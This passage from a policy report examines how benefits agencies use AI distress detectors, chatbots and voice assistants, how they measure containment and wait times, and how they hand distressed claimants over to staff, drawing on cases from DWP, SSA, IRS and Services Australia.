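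The readers should not know which messages the software flagged, because they may assume that the others are harmless. The agency should therefore mix flagged and unflagged messages and hide the scores. At least two people should read each message and record their disagreements, since the practitioners in Singapore often differed. The test should use messages from the same day, and any reader who finds an urgent one should pass it on at once.

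The agency might compare results across age groups, disabled and non-disabled people, and people writing in a first or second language to see whether the detector fails some groups more than others. Each group needs enough urgent cases for this comparison. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that, in some tests, models using health records identified none of the Black patients who had attempted suicide, but one set of test data contained only one such patient and another only twelve. A result of zero is alarming, but a single case is too few to estimate how often the model fails. Even if a detector has an observed recall of 80% on 50 urgent cases in a group, its true recall could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. For a small group, the agency may need several months of data or a larger sample.

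The agency also needs to measure the time from a message's arrival to its flag, from the flag to the first attempt at contact, and from that attempt to reaching the person. A message sent at 6 p.m. on Friday may be flagged within seconds and still wait 63 hours for an official who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday. An average taken over office hours would not show this delay. In the study by Bloom and colleagues, entries were most likely to concern suicide between midnight and 6 a.m. Adult claimants may differ, but the finding is a good reason to report nights and weekends separately.

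A benefits agency that reported only how quickly it responded to alerts would not show how many people it reached. In the later phase of Glasner and colleagues' study, clinicians tried to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert but reached only 42% of those who had triggered one.

### Secrecy and consent

According to an internal DWP assessment reported by The Independent, people whose letters went through the scanner "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of the charity Turn2us objected to this lack of openness about the use of highly sensitive information. The two published records are an improvement, but claimants would have to know the records existed to look for them. DWP's public privacy notice, the *Personal information charter*, says that the department uses AI and profiling, including to offer people extra support, but it does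 not name either detector.

Officials may worry that people who know about a detector will mention suicide to get a faster answer, and some might. The agency could keep the exact words and weights private and still publish how the tool works, how often it errs and whom it fails. The campaign groups Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch argue that outsiders cannot evaluate the DWP's AI systems without more information, according to Computer Weekly. The missing group results and contact times support their argument, and publishing them would not help anyone cheat.

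According to its charter, the DWP processes most personal data because the law requires it or to carry out its public functions, and asks for consent only when people have a genuine choice. This is reasonable for a safety check, because someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent cannot freely refuse its conditions, and an opt-out might exclude people whose lives are in danger.

When the agency acts without consent, it has a stronger duty to explain what it is doing. The charter says that the DWP may use the information it collects for any listed purpose, including detecting fraud. A short notice beside the message box could say that software checks messages for signs of danger, that staff other than fraud investigators see the result, and that nobody reads messages at night. To keep the promise about fraud investigators, the agency would need the same access controls and audits as for a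 vulnerability marker.

A notice will not prepare everyone for a call. Some participants in the study by Glasner and colleagues were surprised when a clinician contacted them, even though they remembered the app's warning that this might happen. One suggested putting the warning on a separate page at sign-up instead of in the terms of service. Privacy at home also matters in a benefits channel. According to the DWP's guidance, both partners in a joint Universal Credit claim can see everything in the journal, so a notice should warn people not to report abuse there and give them a private way to do so. Otherwise, the messages that most need flagging may never reach the detector.

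### Messages without a flag

When staff answer flagged messages first, everyone else can wait longer than they would have without the detector, including people whose urgent messages it missed. In the illustrative month, reviewing flags would also take 4,000 hours away from ordinary messages unless the agency hired more staff.

The DWP says staff will reply to any missed messages through its usual process, but that process can fail. Black Triangle Campaign's *DWP publishes parts of secret reports that show fatal errors* quotes an internal DWP review of a case involving death or serious harm. The review found that a claimant "did not receive responses to journal messages they sent requesting support". The extract does not show whether the detector was in use or whether the missing replies contributed to what happened.

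An agency can limit this risk by setting a maximum waiting time for every message, whatever its score, and hiring enough staff to meet it. If unflagged messages begin to exceed the limit, managers should add staff or narrow what counts as urgent. They should also move a small random share of unflagged messages to the front each day. This would help some people the detector had missed and provide the sample for testing it.

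Online channels can also fail. The DWP took its online benefits services down after a cyberattack in late November 2026, and they were still down on 1 December, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Software cannot detect distress in messages that claimants are unable to send. The agency then needs a phone line with enough staff for the people who would have written, and a list, stored outside the affected system, of anyone whose flag staff had not yet answered.

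## Running a chatbot or voice assistant as the first point of contact

Unlike a message scanner, which passes its results to staff, a chatbot or voice assistant deals with the person directly, so a mistake reaches them before any official can catch it. The harm depends on what the software can do. A misdirected call can waste someone's time, a wrong answer can mislead them, and a wrong change to their records can cost them money.

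### Call steering

The DWP's voice assistant asks callers why they are calling, converts the reply to text and matches it to a known reason. It then connects the caller to a team or points them to a website or another self-service option. It takes about 1 million calls a month, according to DWP's *Conversational Platform*, the department's published record of the tool.

A voice assistant is easier to use than a keypad menu for people who know what they want. The DWP drew up its list of reasons for calling from 80,000 things people said on its phone lines in one week, so the list should cover common requests such as changing an address. But a frightened caller may say, "They've stopped my money and I don't know what to do," which could be about a late payment, a sanction or a debt. Callers can ask for a member of staff, and the assistant should tell them so at the start, because someone who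 is panicking may not think to ask.

The DWP reports that the software recognises speech 97% of the time. If that means 97% of calls, it fails about 30,000 callers a month. The DWP also reports a 21% improvement in sending callers to the right team first time and a 9% increase in "deflection", which means moving callers to another channel, usually a cheaper digital one. The department doesn't report how many deflected callers solved their problem.

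The estimated cost of the next contract more than doubled in seven months, partly because of new forecasts of use. In June 2025 DWP's *Conversational Platform* (2025), an early notice to suppliers, estimated £9 million before tax. The tender notice, DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), estimated £19.5 million, or £23.4 million with tax, for four years from July 2026 and a possible two more. The notice lists deflection and self-service among the aims. An agency buying such a service should tie the supplier's targets to solved problems, because a supplier judged on deflection has an incentive to keep people from reaching staff even when the software hasn't helped them.

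Operators also need a way to turn off call steering. During the DWP's outage in November 2026, nobody could make a new claim or update an existing one online, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). An assistant that keeps sending callers to the website during such an outage leaves them without help.

### Scripted answers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. Users choose from prepared options or type keywords, and the software replies from a script, so it cannot invent an answer, though the scripted answers can still be bad. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, tested 206 routes through the chatbot and found 29 inadequate responses, including broken links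 and a tax form without instructions.

Typing a question worked much worse. The chatbot failed on 44 of the 53 terms the auditors tried. It did not recognise "Debit Card", and it answered some terms with programming code. Spanish speakers could not type a question because their version had no search box. The IRS says it has since fixed the links and responses and has asked its supplier to add a search box to the Spanish version.

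Users can reach staff only at the end of the chatbot session, so a person in distress has to get through the script first. Many users then leave the queue before reaching anyone. They abandoned 33,781 live chats this way between February and December 2023, and 103,057 in 2024.

The chatbot on Atlanta's 311 line, which handles problems such as potholes and missed rubbish collections, also relied on keywords. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 144 survey comments and interviews with 16 people about it. Users had to pick from long lists and start again after a mistake. One asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" When the chatbot had no exact answer, it gave a loosely related one instead of reporting that it had none. One man gave up and phoned, and another participant wanted the option of a live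 agent inside the chat when it went wrong. A distressed benefit claimant would probably find it harder to use, because most of the interviewees were unusually interested in civic affairs and none was trying to find out why their income had stopped.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, put a conversational assistant on its national phone line in April 2025. Callers can speak in their own words, but SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that the assistant has answers to only 74 frequently asked questions. A caller who explains a complicated situation may therefore get a stock reply. When one client of a Philadelphia legal aid group asked whether the agency had processed her request to reconsider an overpayment, the assistant responded with information about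 railroad pensions and domestic partnerships.

That story comes from AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. AARP, which represents older Americans, also made about 25 test calls and found that the assistant could not always answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. That is too few calls to estimate an error rate. The lawyer who told the story also said the assistant had improved dramatically since its launch.

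Callers can leave the assistant by saying "agent", but this has not always worked. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, John McGing, a former SSA employee who phoned on behalf of his son, said the assistant kept repeating generic answers and did not respond when he pressed keys. He reached a person only after the assistant malfunctioned.

### Answers from a language model

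The British government launched GOV.UK Chat in its mobile app in May 2026. The chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude models to write answers based on the government's published guidance, and each answer links to its source. In the weeks after a quiet release in March, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Benefits were among the most popular topics.

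Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot is 90% accurate, up from 76% in its earliest tests. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. In a survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful, though there seem to have been only 45 responses.

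New users see three short screens that explain what the chatbot is for, warn that it can make mistakes and describe how the government uses their conversations. These warnings are sensible, but a distressed person may tap through them without reading. The chatbot also asks people not to share personal information and filters out any they share. It cannot look up a claim or transfer anyone to staff, so a woman who types that her payment has not come and she has no food can get general guidance at best. She must then find the right phone number and explain everything again. The government is working on transfers to departments' staff. Until transfers are available, the chatbot should at least show the relevant phone number and its opening hours whenever someone asks about their own case.

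### Agents that can change a record

Since June 2022, an IRS voice assistant has let callers who pass an identity check set up a payment plan for their tax debt. The inspector general's audit did not test it. In Britain, Anthropic is building an assistant that will answer jobseekers' questions and guide them through government processes, and the Government Digital Service is experimenting with software that completes tasks for people.

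A chatbot or voice assistant can do harm without making a technical error. Suppose a woman phones in a panic about a £900 debt. The assistant offers a plan of £150 a month, and she accepts because she wants the call to end. The plan is valid and the software records it correctly, but next month she cannot pay her rent.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends safeguarding important actions with a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These safeguards are mainly meant for software that citizens send to deal with organisations, but they also suit an agency's own software. The request for confirmation must spell out the consequences. Robodebt's portal asked people to confirm a figure without warning them that it could lead to a debt.

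An agency could let the software set up repayments below a low monthly cap and allow people to cancel within two weeks without giving a reason. Requests to stop a benefit or send it to a different bank account should go to staff. The software should offer to connect callers to a person before they agree to anything, while doing so can still change the outcome.

### Why the containment rate misleads

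Managers often judge these services by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching staff. The rate counts callers who hang up in despair as well as those who get an answer.

Suppose assistants A and B each take 1,000 calls. With assistant A, 600 calls end without reaching staff, so its containment rate is 60%. The agency then contacts those 600 callers and finds that 200 did not get the help they needed, so the assistant helped 400 people, or 40% of callers. Assistant B offers to transfer callers to a person sooner. It contains only 500 calls, but just 50 of those callers do not get the help they need, so it helps 450 people, or 45%.

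| Out of 1,000 calls | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached staff | 400 | 500 |
| Contained and helped | 400 | 450 |
| Contained but not helped | 200 | 50 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 50% |

Assistant B helps more people on its own and fails only a quarter as many, but a manager looking only at containment would choose A. Repeat calls make the measure even worse, because a man who hangs up on the assistant three times in a week counts as three contained calls.

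The US Social Security Administration says it served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. Staff handled about 33 million of those calls, and automation handled most of the rest. Another 25 million calls ended without any service. In the agency's phone survey, 87% said the first contact had resolved their issue. But the agency offers the survey only to people who speak to an employee, so the result doesn't cover callers who dealt only with the software.

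The IRS knows even less about its chatbot. Users see a two-question survey and a message thanking them for helping improve the service, but officials told the auditors that nobody collects or reviews the answers. An internal IRS document nonetheless linked the chatbot to a fall in phone calls.

The IRS's figures for live chat with staff are also unreliable. One report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. The auditors estimated that 46% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 were resolved, or 58% if abandoned chats are excluded, as the IRS normally does. In some of the chats counted as resolved, staff only referred the person to another part of the IRS.

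### Better measures

The table lists four better measures. An agency needs all of them, because each can look good while people are going without help.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved on follow-up | Contact a random sample of users a week later and check their records | People in trouble may not answer |
| Repeat contact | Count those who return within 14 days about the same problem, through any channel | People who have given up do not return |
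| Abandonment | Count those who leave before getting an answer or reaching staff | Software may log a hang-up as a finished call |
| Time to a person | Measure from the first attempt to a conversation with staff, including callbacks | An average hides the longest waits |

Follow-up is the most informative, but the agency has to account openly for the people it cannot reach. For example, if it tries to reach 300 contained callers, 180 answer, and 60 of those say they were not helped, the failure rate among those who answered is 33%. The true rate for the sample is 20% if the 120 who did not answer all got help, and 60% if none did. Checking the files of those 120 for missed payments or later calls would narrow the range.

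Published wait times can easily understate how long callers take to reach a person. The SSA's published "average speed of answer" fell to 7 minutes in September 2025, and the inspector general confirmed that the agency had calculated it correctly. But the measure counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, and about 72% of the calls that reached staff that year were callbacks. In September, people who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, while those who chose a callback waited 62. If callbacks made up the same share of calls that month, the average time to reach a person was about 50 minutes.

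The average speed of answer has since fallen to 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Service may well have improved again, but that figure alone cannot show by how much.

As with a distress detector, the agency should break the results down by group and time of day. If 50 of the 1,000 callers are in distress and the assistant fails 40 of them, the overall result will barely change.

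### What goes wrong for people in distress

Repeated questions are tiresome for anyone, but they are worse for someone whose concentration and self-control are already low, as Christensen and colleagues would predict of people under financial strain or in pain. The lawyer who spoke to AARP said that many of her group's clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want. An agency could set the software to offer a transfer to a person after it fails to understand two replies, and to pass on what the caller has already said. The software should make this offer immediately if the caller mentions suicide, having no food or losing their home, or if a text detector flags the conversation.

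Identity checks can shut out people who are telling the truth. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, needed to give the SSA her new bank details. The online portal did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. She could not reach anyone by phone, and the callback she requested never came. Her payments had stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually resolved the problem.

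The DWP's voice assistant also asks identity questions. It sends each answer to another system, which returns only "right" or "wrong", so a caller who muddles two digits of a date gets the same result as an impostor. Agencies have good reason to protect people's records from thieves and violent former partners, so a failed check should limit what the software discloses or changes. Staff should then be able to confirm the caller's identity another way. If callers have to pass the check before reaching staff, the people with the most confused records will find it hardest to get them corrected.

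Wrong answers about payments are dangerous when they sound complete. The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question. Public Sector Network points out that such an answer may give the general rule correctly but omit the exception or threshold that matters to the person asking. Suppose a man asks whether he can claim a benefit while he waits for his final wages. The chatbot correctly answers yes, but does not mention that the wages will reduce his first payment. He promises his landlord the full amount and cannot pay it. He could have checked the guidance through a link, but he had no reason to look for a condition he had never heard of. For questions about the amount or date of a payment, the software should either take the answer from the person's record or display a message that it cannot answer and offer a member of staff.

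Staff also make mistakes. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that inspectors got a wrong answer to one particular tax question on 20 of 91 unannounced visits to IRS offices, although they did not ask it on every visit. A fair test would ask staff and software the same questions and compare how serious their errors were. It should include vague and upset callers, since a good official will ask what is wrong before answering.

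False reassurance can be worse than no answer, because the person stops looking for help. An official in Atlanta told Zhou and colleagues that the city's system automatically closes chatbot cases at a deadline, even if nobody has dealt with them. The SSA cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day, so someone who was promised a call may wait all evening for it. An assistant should never say that somebody will be in touch unless it has created a task for a named team, with a deadline that managers monitor. At night it should say plainly that no staff are available and give an emergency or crisis number that is staffed.

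### The case for automated first contact

Without automation, many people would wait longer for help. LITRG, which publishes tax guidance, reports that the British government hopes GOV.UK Chat will reduce demand on helplines that take more than 100,000 calls a day. Every simple question the chatbot answers correctly leaves staff more time for someone in trouble. Some people who tried GOV.UK Chat in the pilots said it had saved them a call.

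The SSA's experience supports this only in part. Its inspector general credits the shorter waits to both the new phone system and changes in staffing. The assistant had been running since April 2025. In July, the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day onto the phones, and that month the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Some claimants' representatives also reported in *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) that the person who answered could not help them, which limits the value of a shorter wait.

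Night service is a clearer gain. SSA staff answer the phone from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, but callers can use most automated services at any hour to check a claim or request proof of benefits. Someone worried at 3 a.m. about whether a claim has gone through can find out right away, which may be all the help they need.

Language models could also help people who do not speak the official language well. They can converse in many languages at any hour, which few agencies could staff a phone line to do. Existing public services have been slow to use them for this, as the missing Spanish search box shows. As with distress detectors, an agency should test each language before offering it, and it needs an interpreter ready when the person asks for staff.

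The effect of shame is harder to assess, because none of the audits measured whether people would rather ask a machine than an official about debt or food aid. The psychological costs that Moynihan and colleagues describe make it plausible that some would. In Atlanta, one participant liked knowing that she was dealing with a computer, but the researchers found that people tended to say more to a human and get more detailed information in return. Those conversations were about city services, so they are weak evidence of how people would discuss a debt or a mental illness.

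An agency can test most of these claims on its phone line by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff and the rest to the assistant first. Anyone in either group who mentioned immediate danger would go to staff. Two weeks later, the agency could compare how many people in each group had solved their problem, how long it took and how many gave up. If the assistant is as useful as its supporters expect, callers who speak to it first should do at least as well as those sent straight to staff, including callers who were distressed when they rang.

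## Handing a distressed person over to staff who can act

A caller's case can stall at several points during the handover to staff. The line may be busy, or the official who answers may have no power over the payment. An agency should therefore write a procedure for the whole handover before launch, with a named team responsible for each part.

### Triggers and time limits

Escalation means moving a case from software to a person, or from one member of staff to another with more authority. Anyone who asks for it should get it, without having to give a reason or try the website first. A risk flag should also trigger it, whether the flag comes from a text detector, a marker on the file or something the caller has just said. Repeated failure, such as a third contact about the same missing payment, should trigger it too.

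A threatened loss of income is a less obvious trigger for a handover. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Carri Swann of the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, argued to MPs that safeguards should be attached to types of decision instead of types of people, because stopping a family's whole Universal Credit award during a fraud investigation is enough to make any family vulnerable. This trigger is also easy to program because the agency's system already holds the date on which a payment will stop, whereas a detector has to infer desperation from someone's words.

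Tamara Logan's death prompted a coroner to write to the DWP in January 2026. The department had recognised Logan's vulnerabilities and flagged its paperwork, but still sent her a standard letter "with no attempt to reduce the risk that receipt of the letter would cause", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Tamara Logan Prevention of future deaths report* (2026).

Each escalated case also needs an urgency level and a time limit. The limits below are a starting point for discussion, and an agency would have to adjust them to its own work.

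| Level | Example | When staff must speak to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Someone says they are about to harm themselves | At once, at any hour |
| Urgent | Suicidal thoughts without immediate danger, or no food in the house | Before the call ends, or within an hour of a written message |
| Same day | A payment will stop tomorrow, or a debt letter has left someone in tears | Before the office closes |
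| Routine | A request for a person, with none of these signs | Through the ordinary queue, or within two working days of a written message |

Response time for a written message should be counted from when it arrives, even if no one has opened it. Services Australia requires its child support staff to treat written and spoken statements about suicide with the same urgency and to phone the writer immediately. An agency without night staff cannot meet the first limit by itself and needs an arrangement with a crisis service that can. Software or staff may raise a case's level, but only someone who has spoken to the person should lower it.

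### The warm handover

In a warm handover, the receiving member of staff gets the person and the case history together, so the person does not have to tell the story again. It could work like this:

1. The software tells the person that it is connecting them to staff and how long this should take. It asks for a number in case the line drops.
2. It sends the case history to the receiver's screen before the call arrives.
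3. If a member of staff took the first call, they stay on the line, explain the case and leave only when the receiver has taken it over.
4. The receiver sums up the problem in a sentence or two, and the person corrects any mistakes.
5. Before the call ends, the receiver says what they have done, what will happen next and when.
6. The case stays open until someone records that they have spoken to the person.

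The staff member taking over needs to see the person's own words, because a label such as "high risk" does not distinguish a bereavement from a stopped payment. The same screen should show any upcoming deduction or cut and its date, along with any automated messages the person has already received. It should also show how to contact the person safely, since a call to a shared phone could endanger someone with a violent partner.

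Existing systems often fail to pass a distressed person's information between staff. Services Australia tells child support staff to stay on the line and discuss the case with the social worker, but most of its social workers cannot open the child support computer system and have to confirm the person's details again. DWP's *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24*, which summarises 87 internal reviews, describes a disability benefit case in which staff had no formal procedure for telling colleagues handling the claimant's other benefits about the person's situation. The department says it is developing a digital service that will let staff see customer information across benefits.

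Sometimes the person best placed to help works for another organisation, such as a refuge or a debt charity. A warm transfer still helps, because that organisation learns who is calling and what they need. Outside organisations should also be able to refer people to the agency's own staff. For about two and a half years, British charities could refer cases directly to the DWP's senior safeguarding staff, known as Advanced Customer Support Senior Leaders. Swann told MPs that the department had withdrawn this route and that charities now had to contact it the same way as everyone else.

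If no one is free, the software should not return the person to the start of the menu. Services Australia tells staff to try to book a same-day callback for young people who need a social worker. An agency could apply the same rule to every urgent case and have a duty manager ring anyone whose callback is late. People in immediate danger cannot wait for a callback, so staff have to keep them on the line while a colleague finds help.

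The final check is whether anyone spoke to the person. Errol Graham, a British man, died of starvation after he missed a medical assessment and the DWP stopped his benefit. According to CPAG's *Holes in the safety net*, the department had followed its safeguarding guidance because officials had attempted to visit him first. Under a rule that requires only attempted contact, staff can close a case after two unanswered visits. It would be safer to keep paying the benefit and pass the case to someone more senior, who could contact a relative, the person's doctor or the local council.

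### When someone is in immediate danger

Benefits staff are not counsellors, so they need a procedure simple enough to follow when they are frightened. The DWP's procedure is the Six Point Plan, which staff must use at any sign that a claimant is thinking about suicide or self-harm. DWP's *Suicide or self-harm* sets out the Universal Credit version.

The official takes the statement seriously, stays calm and does not put the caller on hold. They alert a colleague, called a support partner, who listens in, takes notes and looks up phone numbers. The official then asks where the caller is, whether anyone is with them, and whether the caller has already acted or has a plan. They also check the file for earlier concerns. If the danger is not immediate, the official directs the caller to NHS 111, the health service's non-emergency line, and to local support organisations. If it is immediate, any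 member of staff can call 999 without the claimant's consent, but they should explain what is happening so that the arrival of police or an ambulance does not add to the distress. Afterwards, the official and a manager record and review the incident.

Services Australia relies more on specialists. When a caller talks about suicide, the official says, "I would like to connect you to a social worker," and makes a warm transfer through a priority option on an internal line. The social worker assesses the risk. If the caller refuses the transfer or hangs up, the official still consults the social worker, who may try to call back. After 5 p.m. in the caller's time zone, the official asks for consent to connect the caller to police or ambulance, and takes the case to a team leader if the caller refuses. According to Services Australia's *Customers talking about suicide or self-harm*, staff in a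 local office look for a social worker on site before using the phone line.

The Australian procedure connects people with someone who has professional training, which the British plan does not guarantee. But only certain Australian staff, such as team leaders and social workers, may give a person's details to the emergency services without consent, so other staff must find one of them first. When a life is in immediate danger, the DWP's rule is better because it does not depend on a manager being available.

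When a relative, neighbour or landlord raises the alarm, the DWP considers it reasonable to expect them to manage the situation, for instance by encouraging the claimant to see a doctor, and takes no further action if they can. This makes sense for medical help, but it is a poor rule if the claimant is desperate about money, because the person who raised the alarm cannot stop a benefit deduction.

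Neither agency's procedure comes with figures on what happened to the people who went through it. The DWP's reviews show that staff sometimes fail to start the plan. In one case, a claimant wrote to Universal Credit threatening self-harm, but staff did not follow the plan and decided on a sanction without considering the claimant's mental health. In another, staff took no appropriate action when a claimant sent a message saying they were suicidal. The department reviews only its most serious cases, so these examples cannot show how common such failures are. Disability Rights UK reports that frontline staff still do not always follow the rules, citing internal survey results released after freedom of information requests.

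### The power to fix the problem

Under the Six Point Plan, an official can get a claimant a doctor or an ambulance, but none of the steps deals with the benefit payment, which is a serious gap when the payment set off the crisis. The Canary, a left-wing British news site, reported on the inquest into the death of a man named Halliday. He had phoned the Universal Credit line about his January 2025 payment, said he had no money left for rent, and told call handlers that he was having suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist reported that the trigger was "a reduction in his Universal Credit and fear of homelessness". Halliday also had a long history of anxiety and depression, so nobody can say what difference a higher payment would have made. But a handler who takes such a call needs to be able to look into the payment as well as call for help.

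At Services Australia, social workers and compliance staff have separate jobs. The social workers assess needs, offer short-term counselling and refer people to other services. Services Australia says that if a caller is the subject of unfinished compliance action, the social worker may transfer them back to the staff handling it. This is at least a warm handover, but the person ends up with the team whose action may have upset them. It would be better for the compliance official to join the call and change the decision while the social worker is still there.

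Whoever takes the call should be able to pause a deduction while they examine it. Suppose an agency takes £80 a month from a man who insists the debt is someone else's. If the debt team needs ten days to reply and the next deduction is tomorrow, referring him to that team won't stop it. A claimant with no food may need an urgent payment the same day. If a wrong date on the file caused the shortfall, staff also have to correct the record, or the software will make the same cut next month.

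Managers have good reasons to worry about giving frontline staff these powers. In cases the DWP reviewed, one claimant's benefit went to somebody else's account through fraud, and another claimant received a large payment of arrears without the required checks. A lump sum can put someone with an addiction or an abusive partner at risk. An agency can limit the danger by capping each urgent payment and adding checks before bank details are changed. Most holds and small payments could go ahead immediately, with a manager reviewing a sample afterwards. Some will be mistakes, but an agency can resume a deduction it wrongly halted more easily than a family can undo the harm of missing rent.

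### Training and the toll on staff

DWP staff must practise their local version of the Six Point Plan through role-play at least twice a year and review it after any incident. Practice is more useful than reading guidance because the hard part is asking a stranger directly about suicide while arranging for a colleague to listen in. Services Australia gives child support staff suggested questions and tells them never to ask a caller to take back what they have said.

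Training does not help much if staff have no time to use it. Swann told MPs that DWP staff, in the committee's own survey, said most strongly that they lacked time to follow the safeguarding guidance carefully. Swann also called for more expert teams inside the department, so that staff could pass on problems they had little training in. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly recommended more social workers, to support staff as well as benefit recipients, and better ways of referring people to them.

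The DWP reminds employees that they are not responsible for what a claimant goes on to do. After an incident, it encourages them to take a break and offers a 24-hour confidential counselling line. The support partner also takes part in the review, since listening in can be just as upsetting. This support takes staff time, which managers need to plan for. If a crisis call lasts 40 minutes and the official needs another 20 to write the record and recover, the call takes up an hour of that official's time.

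### How many staff a phone line needs

Queueing theory can turn these demands into staff numbers. The standard model, known as Erlang C, assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary randomly around an average, and that nobody hangs up. If calls average ten minutes, each member of staff can take six an hour. The model then gives these average waits:

| Staff | 60 calls an hour | 66 calls an hour |
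|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.8 minutes | Queue keeps growing |
| 12 | 2.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| 13 | 1.0 minute | 2.3 minutes |

At 60 calls an hour, increasing staff from 11 to 13 cuts the average wait from about seven minutes to one. About three of the 13 are free on average. Because calls come in clusters, these spare staff are needed to prevent long queues, though they can look like waste to a manager seeking savings.

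At 66 calls an hour, 11 staff have as much work as they can do. They cannot make up the time lost when the phones go quiet, so the queue has no stable length and tends to grow. The same happens with the original 60 calls an hour if the average call takes 11 minutes instead of ten. An agency that asks staff to spend longer with distressed callers, without hiring anyone, can therefore leave callers waiting longer and longer.

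Moving urgent callers to the front of the queue takes far fewer resources. If three of the 60 calls each hour were urgent and took no longer than the rest, 11 staff could answer them in about 40 seconds on average. Everyone else's average wait would rise only from 6.8 to 7.1 minutes. This is a strong argument for priority lines like the one Australian officials use to reach social workers. But a priority line doesn't help callers whom nobody has recognised as urgent, because they stay in the ordinary queue.

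Some callers hang up before they reach anyone, and those who need a benefit usually ring again. *Due Process on Hold* examines how this affected phone lines in Missouri, where applicants for food aid had to complete an interview and many could not get through. Some tried ten or twenty times. Up to half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and a federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to a fair procedure.

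Erlang A, the formula mentioned in US government guidance, assumes that callers who hang up never return, so each lost caller permanently shortens the queue. The study's model assumes that most of them call again, some after a few hours and others after several days. It also includes callers who must ring again with documents and those who must renew their benefit every six months. At one call centre with 52 staff and about 2,930 calls a day, the model estimated that only about 620 calls came from new applicants and that most came from people calling again. This had to be estimated because the court records do not track repeat calls.

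Bringing the average wait at that centre below one minute would take 125 staff according to the standard formula and 194 according to the new model. At two of the other three centres, the two gave similar staffing numbers. The gaps were largest where the standard formula could not reproduce callers' actual waits, which is some evidence that the missing factor is repeat calls. The study also estimated that the state could get waits below two minutes without hiring anyone if it made calls 75% shorter or required renewals once a year instead of twice. Shortening calls that much would be hard to do safely with distressed people. Fewer renewals would spare staff and claimants a call that many of them do not need.

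Britain may have a similar cycle. Benefits and Work's *DWP privately admits phone delays may be driving rise in risk* quotes a departmental document saying that use of the Six Point Plan during calls is rising across all DWP services, "potentially due to delays impacting the customer experience". If so, long waits are causing some of the crisis calls that then make the waits longer.

### Demand generated with AI

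Some people now use AI when they contact public services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which a public service received more requests, or more complex ones, and an official or other reputable source attributed the change to AI. Nine of the cases concerned benefits and social protection. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. A few of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

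The study cannot show that AI caused these increases, and some began before ChatGPT was released. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text and almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of software working through government websites on its own, and they describe the strain so far as moderate.

Some of this demand is welcome. Someone who could never have written an appeal can now produce one in ten minutes, and may be right about the payment. But an agency with no spare staff can absorb little growth. In the queue example, a 10% rise in calls to 11 staff turned a seven-minute wait into a queue that kept growing. Documents that take 10% longer to read would have the same effect on a team that answers letters. A chatbot that polishes a letter may also remove the wording that would have revealed the writer's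 distress to a detector or an official.

Governments can respond most quickly by making contact harder, through fees, limits on the number of requests or compulsory appointments in person. They had taken similar measures in 14 of the 84 cases. These barriers mainly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or not confident with computers. A limit on messages would be especially dangerous in a benefits channel, because it would block messages from people whose repeated contact should trigger escalation.

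Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing early, partly by building secure digital identity checks into the most exposed services so that one claimant cannot submit hundreds of requests. That would work against mass submissions, but identity checks already lock out some honest people, so an agency that adds them should exempt anyone reporting danger, hunger or a stopped payment. The agency could also use AI to sort and summarise long submissions, as some governments have begun to do, so that staff have more time to answer calls.

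### Legal rights to reach a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, which includes refusing a benefit. Such decisions are prohibited unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies will usually rely on such a law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to the calculation of a credit score when a lender "draws strongly" on the result, so the article may still apply to a benefits agency even if an official glances at the software's output before the decision is made.

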